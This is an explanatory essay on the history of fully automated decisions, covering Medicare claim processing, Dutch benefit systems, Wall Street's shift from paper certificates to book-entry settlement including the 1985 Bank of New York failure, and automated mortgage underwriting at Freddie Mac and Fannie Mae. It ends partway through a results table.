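# Straight-through processing and automatic adjudication: how organizations handed whole decisions to computers

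## What it means to delegate a decision completely

Straight-through processing means handling a transaction from entry to completion with no manual step. The term comes from finance, where the transaction is usually a payment or a securities trade. Insurers and benefits agencies use a related practice, automatic adjudication, in which a computer decides whether to pay a claim or benefit, and how much, without a person judging the case. Banks, insurers, lenders and government agencies developed both practices between the late 1960s and the 2020s, usually computerizing record-keeping first and handing over decisions later.

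Straight-through processing and automatic adjudication overlap but are not the same. When two firms' computers confirm that their records of a trade agree, and the shares are then exchanged for cash, the trade has gone straight through, but nobody's entitlement was in doubt. Software can also adjudicate a claim that a clerk first had to type in from a paper form, so a decision can be automatic even when the rest of the process isn't. The narrower idea of a fully delegated decision matters most for the disputes that followed. Such a decision takes effect without anyone first reviewing the individual case, though people wrote the rules behind it and may hear an appeal against it.

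### One claim from start to finish

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, shows the whole chain at very large scale. In traditional Medicare, doctors and hospitals bill the program for each service, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, hires private contractors to process the bills. The contractors handled more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

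A claim for the same minor procedure on both of a patient's knees, for example, starts at the doctor's office, which turns the visit into codes for the patient, provider, date, diagnosis and service. Some offices send the codes through a clearinghouse, a company that checks claims for missing information before passing them on. Almost all claims reach the contractor electronically.

The contractor's software runs "edits" on the claim. *Medicare Program Integrity* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines an edit as a programmed instruction that compares a claim with Medicare's requirements to approve it, deny it or flag it for review. The front-end edits check that the claim is complete and that the patient, the provider and the dates are in order. A clerk doing these checks could telephone the doctor's office about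 a missing digit.

Next the software compares the claim with others already paid or pending, and rejects or denies exact duplicates. The two knee procedures share a patient, a doctor, a date and a procedure code, so they look like one procedure billed twice. They differ only in their two-letter modifiers, RT for right and LT for left. Suspected duplicates go to more complex edits, to one of the contractor's employees, or to both. An employee could ask for the doctor's notes and see that there were two knees, but the software can't tell the procedures apart if the office forgot the modifiers.

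The next edits apply the coding and coverage rules. For doctors' services, outpatient services and equipment, more than 4.5 million edits check for codes that do not belong together and quantities that make no sense, such as MedPAC's example of a bill for trimming 13 toenails. Other edits check the diagnosis against Medicare's written conditions for covering the service. Here too, the contractor can ask for medical records and have a reviewer judge whether the treatment was necessary.

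If the claim is clean, the contractor must by law pay it within 30 days of receipt or owe interest. If the software or a reviewer denies a claim, the provider or the patient can appeal, first to the contractor and then at four higher levels. Initial denial rates in 2024 were 8 percent for Part A (hospital stays and similar care), 10 percent for Part B (mostly doctors and outpatient services) and 14 percent for equipment and supplies. After payment, contractors may still ask for the records and take money back, a practice known as "pay and chase."

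A person could be involved in every step after intake, but this rarely happens. GAO reported in 2012 that clinicians reviewed the medical record for less than 0.25 percent of claims. That figure is old, but in 2026 MedPAC still describes case-by-case review as limited to a small number of claims.

The reviewers whom software replaced were not always careful judges, either. GAO's *Medicare Part B* (1993) examined four insurance companies that processed claims, and found that their computer programs gave consistent results but could not handle subjective criteria, such as whether care was appropriate. The companies gave those claims to examiners, typically high-school graduates with no medical background, and expected each to decide up to 400 a day, or one every 72 seconds over eight hours. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Study Raises Concerns Over Handling of Medicare Claims* that computers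 were by then resolving 90 percent of Medicare claims.

### The jobs that remain

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out an irony in the classic approach to automating industrial processes. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable try to eliminate the operator, but still leave people some of the tasks. In claims and benefits work, people are left with roughly four such tasks.

Some people write the rules and turn them into code. In Medicare, CMS sets national coverage policies and each contractor may add local ones, so the same claim can go through different automated checks in different parts of the country. Other employees handle exceptions, the cases that the system cannot finish and passes to a person, and others hear appeals. Auditors re-examine finished cases, often by sampling. In its annual error-rate program, CMS reviewed about 37,500 claims in 2025, or about one in 30,000 at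 the volume of fiscal year 2023.

These jobs differ in when, if ever, the person sees a case. Rule writers don't need to see any cases. Exception handlers see a case before the decision, but only if the software sends it to them. Appeals staff see it only if somebody objects, and an auditor may see it months later if it falls in a sample. A wrong decision that the software classifies as routine and nobody contests can therefore go unseen by all four groups.

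### From officials to system designers

Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), wrote the standard account of how public agencies arrived at this arrangement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* traces student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands over several decades.

Grant officers once had a great deal of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car could conclude that the student needed no grant. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucracy" for agencies like this, whose front-line staff in effect make policy through the cases they decide.

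Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officers, though still formally responsible, did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail. From then on, staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided and printed the letter. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that began to replace it around 1996, students enter their own data, so the typists are no longer needed either.

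The authors describe human involvement in individual cases falling from full to partial to none. Their stages apply to organizations, but decisions could reach the last stage before the organization did. From 1986, a person assessed a student's grant application only if the student lodged an objection, so the grant decision was already fully delegated while many staff still worked at screens.

Traffic fines changed more abruptly. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the penalty or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offenses from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed the license plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency's computer issued the fine. The change affected the substance of the law as well as the procedure, because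 prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a driver showed that a traffic sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis did not regard all this as a loss. An official's prejudices no longer affected the outcome, and they cite research by Groothuis and Svensson that found decisions were of better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research came from systems that gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on them too heavily, which suggests that a person plus a computer is not necessarily safer than a computer alone.

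Bovens and Zouridis worried that discretion had moved to system designers, who now chose how to define a vague term or combine two rules, and whose choices applied to everyone. The designers of the student grant system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review such translations, agencies to publish their decision trees, and citizens to have hardship clauses for circumstances the designers had not foreseen.

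Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) partly confirmed this picture. Some officials had kept a little freedom by controlling what they typed in. In the child benefit and income tax systems it describes, the decision rules had become virtually untraceable because the software had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

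### The ten-level scale

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They never intended the scale as guidance for design.

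In the scale summarized by Dawes (2020), the human does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts once the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to act at all.

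The Dutch grant officer pressing a button in the early 1980s was at level 5, while fully delegated decisions belong at level 7 or above. But a whole agency, or even one function within it, rarely operates at a single level. Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 a computer decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases. An insurer would call this the touchless rate, the share of cases completed with no staff involvement. Civil servants decided the rest, because the case carried a fraud flag or had an international aspect on which the database held too little information. Computers likewise decided about 90 percent of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. In both systems, programmed criteria also determined which cases went to a person.

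When applied to benefits, the scale leaves out the person the decision is about, because the only human it includes is the operator. For example, Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns 6 or 12, and the parents receive the underlying decision only if they request it.

### Matching, applying rules and predicting

Computers make at least three kinds of decision in these systems. The simplest is matching, in which the software compares two records to determine whether they agree or describe the same thing. Medicare's duplicate check and the comparison of a buyer's and a seller's records of a trade are both examples. Matching can go wrong when a field is missing or two different events look alike.

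Most benefit and claims systems work mainly by applying rules to facts. This works well for laws with an if/then structure, as Bovens and Zouridis note, but poorly for laws that tell an official to weigh several interests. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists what can go wrong when programmers translate policy into code. They may make mistakes, or they may resolve ambiguities in the policy themselves, which amounts to making policy. The form may also lack a field for the fact that matters. The chapter cites an assessor who recorded that a disabled person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

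In prediction, the software estimates something that nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a bill is fraudulent. The rule comes from patterns in past cases rather than from a legislature or manager. A prediction can be sound on average but wrong about a particular person, and there may be no fact to check it against when the decision is made. Agencies have often used predictions to choose cases for investigators. Medicare's Fraud Prevention System, developed in 2011, searches claims for unusual billing patterns and generates leads for contractors to pursue. It also identifies new edits, which turn statistical findings into rules that automatically reject or deny claims before payment.

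### How a decision can be wrong

An automatic system can approve a request it should have refused, refuse one it should have approved, or get the amount wrong. The type of error affects whether anyone notices and reports it. A patient or doctor whose claim is wrongly denied has a reason to appeal. Someone who receives money in error has little reason to report it, and a person whose benefit is slightly too low may never know.

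Official statistics do not match these categories exactly. US law defines an improper payment as one that should not have been made or that was made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. CMS put the rate for traditional Medicare at 6.6 percent in fiscal year 2025, or $28.8 billion. MedPAC reports that insufficient or missing documentation accounted for 68 percent of that. The figure therefore does not measure how often the software makes mistakes, because a claim can pass every edit correctly and still count as improper if the provider's files do not support it.

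Errors can also be either one-off or systematic. An examiner hurrying through 400 claims makes scattered mistakes, too hard on one patient and too lenient with the next. A systematic error is a single fault in rules, code or data that gives the same wrong result in every case it touches, which is the drawback of the consistency that GAO's auditors praised in 1993. Medicare had edits to limit how many units of certain services a provider could bill for one patient in one day, but a weakness in their structure let some excess claims through. GAO tested paid claims against the limits and found that Medicare had paid $8.6 million on such claims in fiscal year 2010.

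A systematic error should be easier to repair, since one correction to the program stops it for everyone, but undoing the decisions already made is harder. Dutch agencies pass their results along a chain. The income figure set by the tax authority, for example, determines what other agencies pay, and agencies further down the chain accept an earlier mistake as fact. Zouridis and colleagues found that the systems they studied had trouble applying corrections to past decisions. When an agency withdrew a decision it had stored as a code, nobody could delete the code, and staff could only attach a note that it was inaccurate.

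## Securities settlement moves from paper to computer records, 1967–1985

Wall Street turned to computers during a crisis, mainly for matching and bookkeeping. In 1968 the stock markets closed on Wednesdays for about half a year because brokers could not keep up with their paperwork. By the end of 1970 nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms had gone out of business. The industry then built shared computer systems that could handle far more trading, but a fault in one bank's software could now affect a whole market within hours, as happened at the Bank of New York in 1985.

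### A share trade on paper

A broker could agree to a trade in minutes, but settlement, the exchange of securities for money that completes the trade, took days. *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) describes the procedure. The seller had to deliver a signed and notarized stock certificate. The buyer sent it to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. One study estimated that companies on the New York Stock Exchange had to issue 100 million new certificates in 1968.

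Each broker kept two sets of books, one for cash and one for securities. The securities ledger had to balance separately for every stock, because 100 General Motors shares owed to the firm did not cancel 100 Ford shares that the firm owed. The two ledgers also had to agree at the end of the day. A single purchase or sale could take 68 steps. According to *Securities Depositories Go Way Back*, the central depository's own history, as many as 100 people could handle a certificate.

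Brokers already had two ways to reduce the work. Many customers left their shares with their broker, who held them in the firm's name, known as "street name," and credited the customer's account. The exchanges also ran clearing houses, which compared the buyer's and seller's records of each trade and calculated what each firm owed at the end of the day. But no such system covered most over-the-counter trades, which dealers across the country made by telephone, so someone had to send a certificate for each one, usually by mail.

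### The paperwork crisis

In 1965 about five million shares a day changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange. A study the exchange commissioned that year projected ten million a day by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968. On April 1, 1968, daily volume broke the record set in the crash of October 1929, and it set 24 more records before the year ended.

Brokers had five days after a trade to deliver the certificates. If they missed the deadline, the trade became a settlement fail. In April 1968, when the exchange first surveyed the problem systematically, its members had $2.67 billion of fails, and almost $500 million of that was at least a month old. The total peaked at $4.12 billion in December. Many customers refused to pay until they received the certificate, so the broker had to finance the purchase in the meantime. The Rand Corporation estimated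 that fails cost the exchange's members about $180 million in interest and clerical expense in 1968.

The industry first responded by hiring more clerks. By May 1968 member firms employed 28,000, up from 22,000 eighteen months earlier, but the exchange thought they needed another 9,000. Clerks worked ten- and twelve-hour days, six or seven days a week, and at one firm, McDonnell & Co., some had to work standing up. Staff turnover reached 50 percent a year. Tired and inexperienced clerks misplaced certificates and entered trades wrongly, and other clerks then had to trace the mistakes. If one broker recorded a trade incorrectly, the other received a "DK," short for "don't know," and both firms had to investigate.

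From June 1968 until the end of the year, the markets closed on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up. Firms whose records were in order disliked the closings. The exchange also limited the business of firms with the worst backlogs. By June it had restricted 47 firms, over a tenth of the members dealing with the public. From August it required a broker who had failed to deliver shares for 50 days to buy them in the open market, and it later cut the limit to 30 days.

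Fails fell to $1.84 billion by the end of 1969 and to $780 million in July 1970. By then many brokers were in financial trouble, only partly because of paperwork. They had signed long leases and opened hundreds of branches during the boom. Their commission income fell 21 percent in 1969, and partners withdrew capital. By the summer of 1970 the exchange had taken over the affairs of ten firms, all with severe record-keeping problems, and it arranged as many as 80 mergers to save others.

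Bad records also made it hard to tell which firms were insolvent. The exchange required members to hold capital equal to at least 5 percent of their assets, but it calculated that ratio from the firms' own books. An officer of Pickard & Co., one of the first to fail, described his firm as solvent "as far as I know." The exchange did not recognize how much trouble three more brokers were in until shortly before they collapsed in August 1970.

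### Why early computers made some records worse

Before the boom, brokers had sensible reasons to prefer clerks to computers. A mainframe could cost $1 million, and trading volume had never risen three years in a row between the 1880s and the 1960s. In a slump, a firm could lay off clerks but would be stuck with the cost of a computer. By late 1968 most firms had decided they had no alternative to computers. Exchange members spent $28.5 million on computer systems in 1966, $61.8 million in 1968 and $100 million in each of the next two years.

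Wells gives several reasons why these purchases often went wrong. A computer could post entries and balance the books much faster than a clerk, but it could not correct the errors in the records that many firms loaded into it. Brokerage accounts were complicated enough to need new software, which some firms installed before testing it properly. Firms also often stopped keeping manual records as soon as the computer went live, and a few dismissed their senior clerks, who were the most expensive. If the new system then failed, the firm was missing records and had fewer people who knew how to reconstruct them.

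The last of these mistakes seems the most avoidable. A firm that ran both systems side by side for a few months could have found the computer's errors through reconciliation, the comparison of two independently kept records. But it would have had to pay for both systems when it already could not find enough clerks to run one of them.

McDonnell & Co., which had more than 50,000 customers, spent $3 million on a system that was due to start in the summer of 1968 but did not work. By late 1968 the firm had 4,500 errors in its customer accounts, $872,000 in uncollected dividends and $9 million of securities whose owners it could not identify, and it was renting computer time from other firms. McDonnell was one of the ten firms the exchange later took over.

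In May 1968, Lehman Brothers found that it held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not locate and owed clients another $219 million of securities it could not find. Wells attributes much of this to a botched computer installation. Lehman resolved all but $7 million of the discrepancies by the end of the year.

In October 1970, Goodbody & Co.'s accountants announced that a computer glitch had concealed about $7.5 million in liabilities at the firm, one of the largest brokers. Goodbody was already short of capital, and the exchange gave it ten days to find $15 million. Merrill Lynch, the industry's largest firm, took it over and by July 1971 had estimated the hidden losses in Goodbody's books at $24.3 million.

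Errors and bad debts cost member firms a total of $13 million in 1965 and $107 million in 1969. The damage done by computers is hard to separate from the damage done by overworked clerks, because both occurred in the same offices in the same months. But the cases at McDonnell and Goodbody involved specific software failures, and they support Wells's view that automating a firm in a hurry could leave it worse off.

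### Common numbers for securities

A trade involves at least two firms, so better computers inside each firm could solve only part of the problem. The firms' computers first needed a common way to identify the securities traded. A clerk could see that "Gen. Motors com." and "GM common" were the same stock, but a program could match such entries only if somebody had listed every variant.

The CUSIP number gave each security a standard identifier. It is named after the Committee on Uniform Security Identification Procedures, which the American Bankers Association set up in the 1960s. The first six of its nine characters identify the issuer, and the next two identify the particular security, so a company's common stock and its bonds have different numbers. The ninth is a check digit calculated from the other eight, which lets a computer catch most typing errors.

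CUSIP numbers mattered even more for bonds, because a single city or state may have many issues outstanding. By 1980 municipal bonds had an estimated 1.5 million CUSIP numbers. Staff continued to handle securities without a number as exceptions, and in 1993 the central depository was still working to bring them into its system.

### One vault and book entries

The next remedy was to stop moving the certificates. If brokers deposited them in one vault, the vault's operator, called a depository, could record a sale by changing its own ledger, a method known as book-entry transfer. When one broker sells 1,000 shares to another, the depository subtracts 1,000 from the seller's account and adds 1,000 to the buyer's.

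The idea of a securities depository predated the crisis. Germany had had one since Bismarck's time, and the accounting firm Haskins & Sells recommended one for New York in 1937. In 1961 the New York Stock Exchange and three banks began a trial with 15 securities and 31 firms. The trial transferred 14 million shares by book entry before it ended in early 1962.

The law was a larger obstacle than the bookkeeping. Most states required a paper certificate as evidence of ownership, and many required banks and insurers to keep certificates in their own vaults or within the state. The effort to amend the states' commercial codes began in 1962, and the last state to act did so in 1970. Some restrictions on institutional investors lasted well into the 1980s.

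The exchange organized its depository, the Central Certificate Service, in 1964. *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* dates its start to June 1968, on a limited basis, while Wells says it opened in February 1969. The service had computer trouble too, and in March 1969 it stopped accepting new deposits. It did not fully resume until August, although it continued to transfer the shares it already held. By the end of the year, brokers had 464 million shares on deposit. In 1971 the service's managers estimated that it had reduced the number of certificates brokers had to handle by 75 percent.

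The depository therefore came too late to be the main reason the crisis ended. Fails fell by more than half during 1969, even though the service was closed to new deposits for several months that year. Slower trading, more clerks and the exchange's penalties probably did more to reduce fails at first. The depository's main contribution was to prevent the same crisis from returning when trading grew again.

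The depository registered the deposited shares in its own name and passed dividends to the brokers, who passed them to their customers. A customer who had once kept a certificate at home now depended on an entry in a broker's books, and the public had just learned how unreliable those books could be. The industry supported federal insurance partly because customers demanding their certificates back would have added to the backlog and undermined the depository. In December 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which insured a customer of a failed broker for up to $50,000 in securities and $20,000 in cash.

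Banks held large amounts of stock for pension funds and other institutions, and the industry wanted them to own part of the depository. After two years of negotiations and changes to state law, the Central Certificate Service became the Depository Trust Company on May 11, 1973. In 1975 the exchange sold about 39 percent of the company to other users. The number of securities it accepted grew from about 1,200 to more than 13,000 by the end of the decade. Most certificates still existed then, stored in a vault. The depository did not introduce a program for bonds that had no certificates for investors until 1982.

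### Netting

Netting reduces the number of deliveries, whether on paper or by book entry. Suppose that broker A buys 500 shares of a stock from B and sells 300 to C, and that B buys 200 from C, all at $50 a share. The brokers have traded 1,000 shares in three transactions. The clearing house adds up each firm's purchases and sales:

| Firm | Bought | Sold | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | Receives 200 | Pays $10,000 |
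| B | 200 | 500 | Delivers 300 | Receives $15,000 |
| C | 300 | 200 | Receives 100 | Pays $5,000 |

B delivers 200 shares to A and 100 to C. If each certificate covers 100 shares, three certificates change hands instead of ten. The more often firms trade the same stock with each other, the more paper this saves.

The older clearing houses did this calculation for each day's trades and then told one firm to deliver shares to another. If the delivery failed, the two firms had to sort out the debt. In the 1970s, the clearing houses and the depository introduced continuous net settlement, in which each firm owes shares to the clearing house or is owed shares by it. Anything unsettled carries over into the next day's calculation. If B can deliver only 200 of the 300 shares it owes, it starts the next day owing 100. If B is due to receive 100 shares of the same stock that day from a trade with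 any other firm, the two amounts cancel and nobody has to track down the original trade.

Netting works only if the clearing house has matching records of every trade. Over-the-counter dealers had no central place to submit these records until the new NASDAQ computer network began collecting the details of their trades. Nationwide clearing for their market followed in 1972. In 1977 the clearing operations of the two New York exchanges and the over-the-counter market merged into the National Securities Clearing Corporation.

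Institutional trades remained difficult because the broker, the investment manager and the custodian bank all had to agree on the details. The depository introduced an automated system for reaching this agreement in 1973, and from 1983 stock exchange rules required brokers to settle most institutional trades through it. Later efforts to shorten the settlement period built on the same system.

### The Bank of New York failure

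US government bonds began moving to computer records in 1968, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started a book-entry system for them. By 1985, banks transferred the bonds through the Federal Reserve's electronic network, Fedwire. The Bank of New York, one of four institutions that cleared most of these trades for the major Wall Street brokers, received bonds from sellers and passed them on to buyers.

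Fedwire exchanged bonds and money at the same moment. When a bond arrived, the network automatically took the price out of the Bank of New York's account at the Federal Reserve. When the bank sent the bond on to the buyer, the network put money back. The account was often briefly overdrawn during the day, which was normal as long as bonds kept going out.

On Wednesday, November 20, 1985, the bank processed a record number of transfers. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, reconstruct what happened from congressional testimony and press reports. A flaw in recently installed software made it fail at 32,000 transactions, a number the bank reached that day. The failure damaged the database that the bank used to work out where each bond should go. The bank could still receive and pay for bonds, but it could not send them on.

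*Moths to the Flame*, a popular book about computing, describes the fault in more detail but doesn't cite sources. According to the book, a counter assigned a storage location to each incoming transaction. After about 65,000 transactions the counter returned to zero, and new records overwrote old ones that the bank had not yet processed. Another part of the system used a much larger counter and did not account for the reset. The two accounts give different numbers, but they may be describing the same kind of mistake. A 16-bit counter has a maximum of 32,767 if it allows negative numbers and 65,535 if it doesn't.

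Early on Thursday the bank told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was still finishing the previous day's work, which seemed routine. The New York Fed learned of a software problem at around 11:30 a.m., but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not send out bonds. The overdraft had passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was close to $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. Fedwire made the deductions automatically, so no official had to approve each payment that added to the overdraft.

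The New York Fed kept Fedwire open into the night to let the bank send out what it could and borrow from others. When the network closed at 2:15 a.m., the New York Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, about one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest such loan it had made yet. The bank had also miscalculated its position and was overdrawn by another $1 billion. On Friday it fixed the software and repaid the money with interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* put the interest at $5 million.

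The problem came to light in less than a day largely because the Federal Reserve kept its own record of every bond delivered and every dollar paid, and the overdraft in the bank's account there grew by billions of dollars an hour. The buyers were also waiting for their bonds. At Goodbody, the faulty computer had concealed the liabilities in the firm's own books, and it took accountants to find them. The repair at the bank was slower than the discovery, because the overdraft showed how much money was missing from the account, but the bank had to rebuild its database to learn where the bonds belonged.

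Volcker (1985), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the loan before a House subcommittee. He argued that if the New York Fed had refused to pay for the incoming bonds, other firms would have run short of cash and the problem would have spread. Events on Friday gave his argument some support. The New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for the bank for about an hour and a half, and its president testified that some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer securities among themselves. The loan was also well secured, mostly by the undelivered government bonds.

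Ennis and Price are less sure that the rescue was efficient. If clearing banks expect the Federal Reserve to lend whenever their computers fail, they have less reason to pay for testing and backup systems, and brokers have less reason to choose a reliable bank. They also question whether bystanders were really at risk, since everyone in the clearing system had a contract with someone else in it and could have negotiated over the risk in advance. That seems a lot to expect of a bond dealer who couldn't see the bank's software, but their point about incentives holds either way. The bank paid 7.5 percent on the main loan, less than banks were then charging each other overnight. Volcker replied that the low rate was offset because the bank also had to finance about $25 billion of bonds overnight without earning interest on them. He admitted that this offset was luck and suggested a penalty rate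 for such cases. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) followed in May and was aimed specifically at loans that banks needed because of computer breakdowns and other operating problems.

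## Computers begin to decide on credit and insurance claims, 1985–2005

The computers that settled securities trades mostly checked whether two records agreed. Between 1985 and 2005, lenders and health insurers began to use computers for decisions that underwriters and claims clerks had made, such as whether to approve a mortgage or pay for a prescription. Lenders first needed a reliable way to predict who would repay, and insurers needed common codes and formats, which the drug business adopted years before doctors and hospitals did.

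### Scorecards

A credit scorecard gives points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. The lender approves anyone who reaches a cutoff and often refers a band just below it to staff. An invented scorecard for a small loan might look like this:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Time in current job | Under two years 10, longer 25 |
| Home | Rents 15, owns 30 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None 40, one 20, more 0 |
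| Credit card balances | Over half the limit 10, lower 30 |

Suppose the lender approves applicants with 100 points or more, declines those below 80 and refers the rest. A woman who has held her job for five years, rents, has never paid late and has nearly full credit cards gets 25 + 15 + 40 + 10 = 90 points, so her application goes to a loan officer. If she pays her cards down to below half the limit, she gets 110 points and the loan is approved without anyone looking at her file. The loan officer could ask why her balances are high, which the scorecard cannot take into account.

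A statistician derives the points from past loans by marking each loan as repaid or defaulted and estimating how strongly each fact predicts default. The lender then chooses the cutoff based on what it earns and loses. If a repaid loan earns the lender $60 and a default costs it $900, the lender breaks even when one borrower in 16 defaults, because the other 15 bring in $900. It would put the cutoff near the score at which about 6 percent of past borrowers defaulted, and could move it later if its costs changed.

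Lenders had used scoring for some kinds of consumer credit for several decades before it became common in mortgage lending in the 1990s, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). One reason for the delay was that the house secures the loan. Many economists in the 1980s modeled default as depending on whether the house was still worth more than the debt, and left out the borrower's credit record.

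### From copying underwriters to predicting default

Mortgage underwriters worked from "knockout" rules, which set limits on measures such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), one major weakness was often enough to disqualify an application under these rules, whatever its strengths. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes a less rigid practice. Underwriters had no trouble with applications that cleared every limit, but in marginal cases they used their own judgment about whether, for example, a large down payment made up for a low income.

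Some lenders tried to program underwriters' judgment into computers. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced a system in 1993 that its developers had built by observing expert underwriters. Its main purpose was to let each employee handle more loans. Such systems were fast and consistent, but by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted their accuracy. The developers had copied the underwriters without checking whether their judgments were right. Mortgage defaults are rare, so an underwriter might approve loans for years without seeing enough defaults to learn which combinations of risks were dangerous.

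The alternative was to build scorecards from the records of thousands of loans. Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, were well placed to do this, and lenders had strong reasons to follow their standards. FICO scores, which date in their modern form from 1989, condense a person's credit record into one number. In the early 1990s Freddie Mac found that borrowers with a score below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. People still made the lending decisions, but in July 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a fuller one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one.

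Freddie Mac also produced a one-page worksheet for an affordable-housing program. Unlike on an ordinary scorecard, points counted against the borrower, and the maximum was 15. Foote and colleagues apply it to hypothetical loans for 90 percent of a house's value. A borrower whose debt payments take more than half of her income gets 30 points for that, but an excellent credit score takes off 16, so she passes with 14. Another borrower gets no points for his low payments but 17 for a credit score of 640, so he fails. A traditional limit on payments would probably have rejected her and accepted him.

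In a trial, the worksheet predicted foreclosures better than human underwriters did. Freddie Mac had bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender, and its quality-control staff believed the loans were outside its risk guidelines. Scoring 700 of them on the worksheet took a few hours. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method passed about half of the loans it examined, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like the ones they had approved, and Straka, whose account Foote and colleagues follow, compared the underwriters' ratings to flipping coins.

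### Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector

By 1995 both companies offered lenders software that applied their rules, called Desktop Underwriter at Fannie Mae and Loan Prospector at Freddie Mac. A lender's employee typed in the details of the borrower and the loan, and the program reported how the company would treat the loan. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, explain that early versions of Desktop Underwriter largely automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, while Loan Prospector used new rules derived from statistics.

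Freddie Mac kept the rules in Loan Prospector secret. After complaints from borrowers and lenders, it disclosed in 2000 that the program considered 14 factors. The most important were the borrower's equity in the house, the type of loan and the credit scores. Fannie Mae listed ten factors, with the credit score first. Neither company gave the exact weights, so loan officers could no longer work out an applicant's result by hand, as they could with the worksheet.

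Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution" for most conventional mortgages, and "accept" or "refer" for loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration or the Department of Veterans Affairs. An "accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" and "refer" meant that an underwriter had to examine the application, and the underwriter could still find it eligible. Freddie Mac still uses "Accept" and "Caution" in the program's successor.

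The program could therefore approve a credit risk by itself, but it could not turn anyone down. An underwriter could correct the mistake if the program was too strict and the lender was willing to pay for a manual review, but if it was too lenient, the loan could go ahead without an underwriter checking it. Some lenders ran every application through one of the programs and then underwrote by hand those it had not approved. But manual work was expensive, and a Bank of America executive complained in 2003 of "many manual processes eating around profitability."

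Lenders adopted the programs slowly. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, and neither company accepted the other's results, so a lender that wanted to compare the two had to pay twice. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," one lender said in 1997. Less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either program in the first half of that year. Then falling interest rates brought a rush of refinancing in 1998, and lenders that would once have had to hire underwriters turned to the software. By 2001, just over 60 percent of eligible loans went through one of the programs.

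Staff still had plenty to do on an approved loan. Gates, Waldron and Zorn, who worked at Freddie Mac, wrote in *Automated Underwriting* (2003) that the time needed to process an application had dropped from days or weeks to minutes. Yet Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that automated underwriting shortened the average time from application to closing by only about four days, with a larger effect for applications that ended in denial. The software had sped up one step in a long process, and loans made without any staff came later.

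### Freddie Mac tests its own product

The best-known comparison of automated and manual underwriting is by Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002). They used the same nearly 1,000 loans as the worksheet trial. A lender's staff had approved the loans in 1993 and 1994, and Freddie Mac had bought them in 1995. The researchers took the human reviewers' ratings, ran the loans through reconstructions of the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector, and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind on their payments.

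Gates and colleagues reprinted the results with payment records up to the middle of 2001. In the table below, a late-payment rate of 1 is the average for all the loans.

| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | Share, 1995 version | Late rate, 1995 version | Share, 2000 version | Late rate, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
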